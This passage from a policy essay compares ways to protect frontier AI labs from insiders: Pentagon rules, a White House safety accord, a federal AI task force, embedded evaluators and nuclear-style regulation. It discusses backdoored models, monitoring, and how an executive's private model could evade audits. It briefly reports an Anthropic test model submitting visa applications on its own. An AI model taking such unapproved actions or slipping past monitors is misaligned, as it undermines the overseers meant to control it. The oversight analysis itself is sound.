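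The rule offers some protection against insiders at the laboratory. If officials examined updates before approving them, an engineer with a grudge could not secretly send a sabotaged update to the army's model. The rule would not help if she had planted a flaw in the model before it was delivered.

It also removes a check on officials. If a company learned that the secretary of war was using its model to watch his political opponents, it could complain or sue, but it could not switch the model off. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship, but makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warns in the same article that this kind of accountability works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances.

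### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run many of the models, did not sign.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*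 notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

The accord is about rogue models, and its four layers do not mention vetting staff or guarding the weights. They might still catch some insiders. An auditor who tested whether a coding model behaved "as intended" could find the faulty password checks that the engineer had trained into it. But the phrase leaves open whose intentions count. If the chief executive had ordered a version that served only him, it might pass the same test because it would behave as he intended.

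On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how its controls will work. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

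The committee is the only layer that ranks above the chief executive. It could restrain him if its members were willing to dismiss him and able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any directors who sat on the committee.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Emil Michael of the Department of War, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include Vice President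 JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. The force is separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force.

The Force has a broad remit but seems to have no legal powers of its own. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave companies mainly responsible for managing risk. It will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend improvements under existing law. The government can extend its work or transfer it to an agency.

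The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to complete its work, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Only the last seems likely to include insiders.

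This is a missed opportunity, because the Force's leaders know the vetting system well. The director of national intelligence sets the government's rules for clearances, and Kupor's agency sets the standards for checking whether applicants are fit for federal jobs. They could design a vetting scheme for laboratories without creating a new body.

For now, the Force mainly wants to hear about incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael is building a system that laboratories will use to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Early reports could help the FBI catch a foreign agent working at several companies. But Michael also wrote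 the memo that the Pentagon used to justify treating Anthropic as a security risk, so the company may be reluctant to tell him more than it must.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company, a more intrusive arrangement than an annual audit. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

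Embedded evaluators could learn things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as which team suddenly stopped discussing its work. They might also notice the chief executive's private model. A model uses chips whenever it runs, so evaluators with access to the data centre's records could compare the computing power in use with the list of approved work. This would make a large training run hard to hide. One person asking an existing model for advice would use far less computing power, and evaluators would probably need complete logs to detect it.

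Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them and whom they may report to. An evaluator who can report only to the chief executive offers little protection if the chief executive misuses the model. If the chief executive can also end the evaluation at any time, he will have good reason to do so just before the misuse begins.

| Arrangement | Can the company decline? | Lone employee | Foreign agent | Executive |
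|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor rules | Yes, by refusing classified work | Good protection for classified work only | Good protection for classified work only | Investigators vet him, and the government can keep him out of some programmes |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Yes | Some help from better vetting | The most help, through intelligence and vetting | Almost none |
| Rule against disabling military systems | Yes, by refusing military work | Blocks tampering after delivery | Blocks tampering after delivery | Stops him cutting off the military, but not misusing his own copy |
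| White House accord | Yes | Tests may reveal tampering | Little | Depends on the directors |
| Super Intelligence Force | It can withhold information, but may face pressure | Helps mainly after an incident | Could connect incidents at several companies | Little |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | May notice tampering | Little | Some, until he sends them away |

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

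Supporters of custody can fairly object that when security slows a laboratory down, its chief executive will choose to do less than the laboratory promised. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would protect their unreleased model weights, including from insiders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on their public record of keeping such promises. Weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 22.9 percent, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. Some of the low scores may reflect sensible secrecy, since publishing defences helps attackers.

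Voluntary promises can also weaken when governments change. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under the new administration, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

OpenAI's recent history also supports the objection. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, some staff who raised security concerns with the company's leaders concluded that the leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

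The objection is persuasive against relying on promises but not for state custody, because the government can impose binding rules on companies it does not run. It has done this with nuclear power for decades. Private companies own most American reactors, and federal rules require them to vet everyone who can enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. They must check identity, past jobs, credit and FBI criminal records, and require a psychological assessment and drug tests. Supervisors must then watch for worrying behaviour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also normally stations at least two inspectors at each plant. They resemble embedded evaluators, except that the company cannot send them away. The commission moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

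The Commission can also punish a company severely without the government owning its reactors. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the president of the company that ran it resigned.

Congress could write similar rules for any laboratory whose models passed a certain level of ability. The rules could require vetting in proportion to access, complete logs, and resident inspectors who could read them. They could also bar the chief executive from dismissing the head of security without an inspector's agreement. The penalties would have to be larger than those in some existing programmes. Steptoe's *Cyber Offensive* describes a scheme in which private companies that pass background checks may carry out operations against foreign cybercriminals.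 The companies may have to deposit at least $1 million, which they can lose if they break their contract, but losing that amount would have little effect on a frontier laboratory.

Binding rules have some support even within the industry. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The White House accord also leaves room for its steps to become law one day. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11, including the ban on unlawful surveillance, into defence and intelligence legislation. The administration has shown less interest; the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

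A regulator would still answer partly to the president, who has dismissed one member of the nuclear commission. But an official who wanted to misuse a model would need the company to help and the regulator to stay silent, and the company's staff could refuse or tell a court.

It would also be harder to shut down a laboratory than a power plant. Peach Bottom's owners lost money during its two-year shutdown, but no competitor overtook them. A laboratory that stopped for two months might lose its lead, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, so officials would hesitate to close it, and the chief executive would know this. Penalties for individuals would be easier to use. If someone commits deliberate misconduct, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ban him from the work it regulates, even if he is an executive, while the plant keeps running. A similar law for AI could end a chief executive's access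 to his laboratory's models without stopping anyone else's work.
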